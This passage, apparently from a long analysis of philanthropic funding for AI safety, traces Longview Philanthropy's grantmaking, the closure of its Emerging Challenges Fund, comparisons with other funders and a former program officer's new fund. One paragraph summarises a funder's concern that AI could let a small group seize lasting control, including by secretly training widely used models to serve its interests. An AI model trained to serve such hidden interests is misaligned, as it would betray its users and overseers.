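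Only the 2025 figures allow an estimate of how much of the program's grantmaking is unpublished. Longview directed more than $50 million that year across all its subjects. The ECF had $1.5 million to give, about 3% of that, and made six of the more than 50 grants. The proportion may have been different when John was there, because Longview moved less money then, but it has published no comparable total for those years. The published AI grants from 2022 to 2024 add up to about $1.4 million, or slightly more with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience included, and judging the whole program by them could easily lead to a wrong conclusion.

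### The fund's last two years

The $1.5 million in 2025 came from 2,171 donors, who gave an average of about $690 each. In its first few months, the ECF had raised $175,000 from 295 people. Despite this growth, it was still a very small part of Longview's work.

When Longview appealed for more donations in November 2025, the first commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, instead recommended the private Frontier AI Fund, which he expected to support AI safety charities where extra money would do a lot of good. He did not mention the ECF. This is only one person's view, and he may not have meant it as a criticism, but the fund he preferred was closed to most of the people the appeal was addressed to. Longview reports in *Frontier AI Fund* that the fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, and it offers the full report only to people considering a gift of more than $100,000.

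Longview decided in 2026 to close the ECF. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention, and that Longview's strength is advising major donors. This explanation is believable because four people managed the ECF, including Longview's chief executive and two nuclear weapons specialists, and a single large donor could easily give more than the fund raised in a year.

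The ECF granted more than $3.5 million between 2022 and the announcement of its closure. Donations that reached Giving What We Can by 30 September 2026 will go into a last round of grants. Longview referred donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which supports work on the same risks and had given some of its money to the ECF. Longview said it had not evaluated that fund in depth. It also promised a final grants report before the end of 2026, but its notice still listed the report as planned on 21 November.

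## Where the program stood among other AI safety funders

In 2024, when John left Longview or was about to, the organisation directed at most about $30 million to projects, and AI received only part of that. This ceiling follows from a statement by a Longview employee, cited in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of who pays for work in the field. The employee put the 2025 total at over $60 million, more than twice the 2024 figure. (Longview's own figure of over $50 million dates from November 2025, before the year had ended.)

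Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was far larger. It committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, AI security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI work only | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
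| Longview, all subjects | At most about $30 million | Over $60 million | About $350 million, by extrapolation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mostly AI | – | $34 million | $20–40 million planned |

Longview's total was less than a fifth of Coefficient's AI giving in both 2024 and 2025, even counting its nuclear weapons grants. Longview may be catching up, but the 2026 estimate is shaky. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled the increase in a figure on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. A few very large gifts could explain the rise, and they might not recur. Coefficient was also growing fast. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

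For most of John's time at Longview, the sums were smaller across the field. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, cites a LessWrong estimate that Open Philanthropy spent about $336 million on AI safety from 2017 to 2024. Spending did grow, but this estimate and Coefficient's own figures probably don't count the same things. If they did, half of the money would have been spent in 2024 alone.

### Different ways of giving

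Coefficient makes large grants and finds most of them through its own research. The Bulletin counted 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, an average of nearly $1.8 million each. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution, which does alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. That is more than double what Longview directed to all its projects in 2025.

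The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, from $5,000 to $200,000. The Bulletin estimates its spending at only about $3 million, though the fund has paid out more in the past and hasn't published a payout report for a long time.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the most useful comparison with Longview because it also helps a rich person, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, decide where to give his money. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, then revised their estimates after talking to each other. Tallinn set how much he would defer to each evaluator. Software then simulated how the money would be divided, and he could adjust the result.

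The fund publishes nearly all of the resulting grants, along with the amount each panel recommended, so the public can see where the evaluators disagreed. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, the main panel recommended $46,000 and a smaller panel concerned with freedom recommended $1,561,000. Longview may report disagreements like this to its donors, but it doesn't publish them.

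Longview's ECF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund often support the same organisations. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR, $919,000 for FAR.AI and $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The ECF had given all three much smaller amounts in 2023 or 2024.

### Who paid for Longview

Open Philanthropy paid much of Longview's running costs towards the end of John's time there. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* lists four grants under December 2023, worth about $4.0 million in total. An earlier version listed three grants worth about $3.3 million.

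The next award, in October 2024, was much larger, but its exact size is uncertain. One of Open Philanthropy's descriptions puts it at $15,162,840. Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* and Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to Longview both put it at $15,961,273. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. The higher figure may include a later addition, as happened with the December 2023 award.

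Even the lower sum is about half of what Longview directed to projects in 2024. That sum presumably covers several years, since Longview had only 24 staff at the end of 2025. The list has ten entries, including the OECD project and $500,000 for nuclear security grantmaking. About nine-tenths of the money was for running costs.

Paying for an adviser makes sense for Open Philanthropy if the adviser brings in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere or not been donated. A donor who already planned to give to AI safety adds no new money by going through Longview, although the grants may be better chosen. Longview doesn't publish enough about its donors for outsiders to tell how much of the money was new. It introduced three donors to the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, and all three signed. This is a modest sign that Longview recruits philanthropists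 as well as guiding them, though the pledge doesn't commit anyone to funding AI safety.

Longview can widen the field's sources of money even if Open Philanthropy pays all its staff, because its donors' money is their own. If Open Philanthropy later cut its support for a grantee, a gift from one of those donors could keep the grantee's staff employed. It is harder for Longview to widen the range of opinions about how to spend money in the field, because its largest known backer, Open Philanthropy, is also the field's largest grantmaker. Longview's staff have a reason not to stray too far from Open Philanthropy's views, even if nobody there ever comments on a grant. Nothing on the public record suggests that Open Philanthropy steered any of Longview's grants.

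Longview and Coefficient agree on some grantees. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) says that both had evaluated the research group and were recommending it to donors in their networks. They may have independently concluded that Forethought was a good organisation, or they may have started from the same assumptions.

Coefficient Giving, which backs Longview, has also become its competitor for donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that in 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the year before. It also expanded its partnerships team from two people to ten. The $200 million covers all its causes, including global health, but it is more than three times Longview's total. When John was advising donors, Longview could more easily present itself as the way for new money to enter the field.

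### The argument from gaps

Longview's answer to the problem of size is that a smaller donor can pay for what a bigger one leaves out. In its 2025 post to prospective donors, it named three kinds of opportunity:

- projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund fully;
- projects that need, or would benefit from, a donor with a particular profile, such as one from a particular country;
- projects that would be better off with more donors.

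Longview wrote that such gaps can make an extra donation several times more valuable than one from existing donors, but it gave no calculation.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion a year, but it says staff time, not money, is its main constraint. It expects to keep refusing many good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. A second team of grantmakers can therefore still find worthwhile projects that large donors won't fully fund. Longview Philanthropy names US policy advocacy as one underfunded area that its AI team supported in 2025. But a project may also lack money because other funders examined it and found it weak. Longview's value to a donor depends heavily on whether it can tell such projects from good ones that were passed over.

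Some projects plausibly need a particular kind of donor, though this need is probably less common. A group that works on one country's laws, for example, may look more credible with money from that country. Longview offered to match donors with grants by geography and industry, which a public fund cannot do for each donor.

Having more donors makes a group more independent, which was the point of the ECF's many-donors test, but it adds less to the total amount of work if the large donor then gives less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to address this with matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the grantee raises money from others. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended in 2025, including $428,000 of METR's $548,000.

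At the rates the fund mentions, an outside dollar could bring in between 50 cents and three dollars of Tallinn's money, up to the limit of the pledge. Matching is one way a donation could be worth several times its face value to the grantee. But the gain to the field is smaller, because Tallinn can spend unclaimed money elsewhere.

### Longview after John

From December 2024 to September 2025, Longview Philanthropy raised $20 million for the Frontier AI Fund, its private fund dedicated to AI, and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each. The ECF had $1.5 million to give in all of 2025. The Frontier AI Fund's grantees worked on research, engineering, fieldbuilding, communications and advocacy, but Longview did not name them on the fund's page. A later version of the page kept the number of organisations but omitted the amounts raised and paid.

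Longview's advisers also began spending more time with donors who already accepted the case for AI safety and wanted help giving faster or better. They held sessions for a group of finance professionals in December 2024 and for employees of a technology company two months later. Their main advisory work was still educating much richer newcomers.

Longview's staff grew with its funding, from four grantmakers across all its subjects in early 2025 to ten by January 2026, six of them on AI. The new AI director, Michael Aird, came from the research organisation RAND, where he had been an associate director of its centre on AI and security, according to MATS's *Michael Aird*. Unlike John, he had spent years working on AI policy before he took the job. His career also shows how closely the field's funders and grantees are connected, since he co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and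 sits on the board of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019.

John had covered AI governance under a single title. By November 2026, Longview had separate people working on preventing the theft of AI models, verifying how computing power is used, US policy, and AI policy in middle powers. Of the two people on the AI team in early 2025, only Zach Freitas-Groff was still on the staff page.

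In June 2026 Longview was trying to hire up to three more people for US policy. Its job advert, *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, listed salaries of $120,000 to $240,000 or more, and Longview expected the new staff to recruit founders for new organisations. Advising donors was optional, and a grantmaker in John's old field could now leave most of that work to a separate department.

Longview also began to invite applications openly. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* sought work on the danger that AI could let a small group gain lasting control over everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and judges, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs, that check would weaken. A group might also keep the most capable systems for itself, or secretly train widely used models to serve its interests. Longview admitted that it had no detailed forecast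 of how this could happen, but thought it plausible that hard-to-reverse steps could come within five years.

The request covered twelve areas, from making AI agents obey the law to overseeing governments' use of AI and limiting mass surveillance. Typical grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million a year, for six to 18 months, with separate funding for people who wanted to move into the field. Longview listed five criteria for judging proposals:

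- the theory of change;
- the applicant's record;
- strategic judgment;
- the project's risks;
- cost-effectiveness.

This goes some way towards meeting Green-Lowe's complaint about unwritten standards, though Longview still did not say how much each criterion counted.

The subject is closer to John's academic work than anything the ECF funded, since Longview was now inviting proposals for new institutional designs and better legislative oversight of AI. But Longview made this change after he left and did not credit him with it.

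### John's guide and fund

After a period of independent work, John became Senior AI Program Officer at the Effective Institutions Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to improve decision-making in important institutions. There he wrote *The Foundation Layer*, a guide for donors on preparing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He also manages a fund of the same name, which anyone can give to online. People planning large gifts can ask him for help, as they could at Longview.

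John almost certainly did not found the Effective Institutions Project, though some online profiles say he did. Its chief executive is Ian David Moss, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Ian David Moss*. InfluenceWatch's *Effective Institutions Project (EIP)* cites the Project's website as it stood in September 2023, when John was working at Longview.

The same profiles credit him with more than 100 grants worth $70 million. The page for his fund gives no total, and no published list of grants supports the figure. If it is accurate, it probably includes several years of grants at Longview, because the money known to have reached the Project is far smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $378,000 for the whole organisation in 2025, of which $358,000 depended on matching donations. If the $70 million does include Longview grants, it is unclear how much of it to credit to him.

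Effective Institutions Project lists five areas for the fund. Most have some precedent in Longview's published grants, and all five overlap with what Longview has done since.

| The Foundation Layer Fund | Closest ECF grants, 2022–2024 | Longview's work in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment science, to make AI reliably follow instructions | CHAI, Harvard, FAR.AI | Research supported by the Frontier AI Fund |
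| Technology to stop dangerous capabilities spreading and to verify treaties | US–China talks, at most | Hardware-enabled mechanisms and checks on computing power |
| Defences against pandemics that AI helps to cause | Biosecurity grants | Tests of whether AI could help with biological misuse |
| Preventing concentration of power, through model audits, human oversight and economic design | ARC Evals, for testing models | The 2026 request for proposals |
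| Talent and infrastructure for the other four | CHAI and Horizon | Fieldbuilding and career grants |

None of the five areas listed by John's fund is devoted to ordinary policy work. The list leans towards research and technology, including tools that would make a treaty enforceable once governments had agreed to one. Policy dominated the ECF's AI grants in 2024, and by 2026 US policy was one of Longview's main priorities. John, who ran Longview's governance grants, therefore now appears to give policy advocacy less prominence than Longview does. However, a list of areas is weaker evidence than a list of grants, and he may still support policy groups under one of the five headings.
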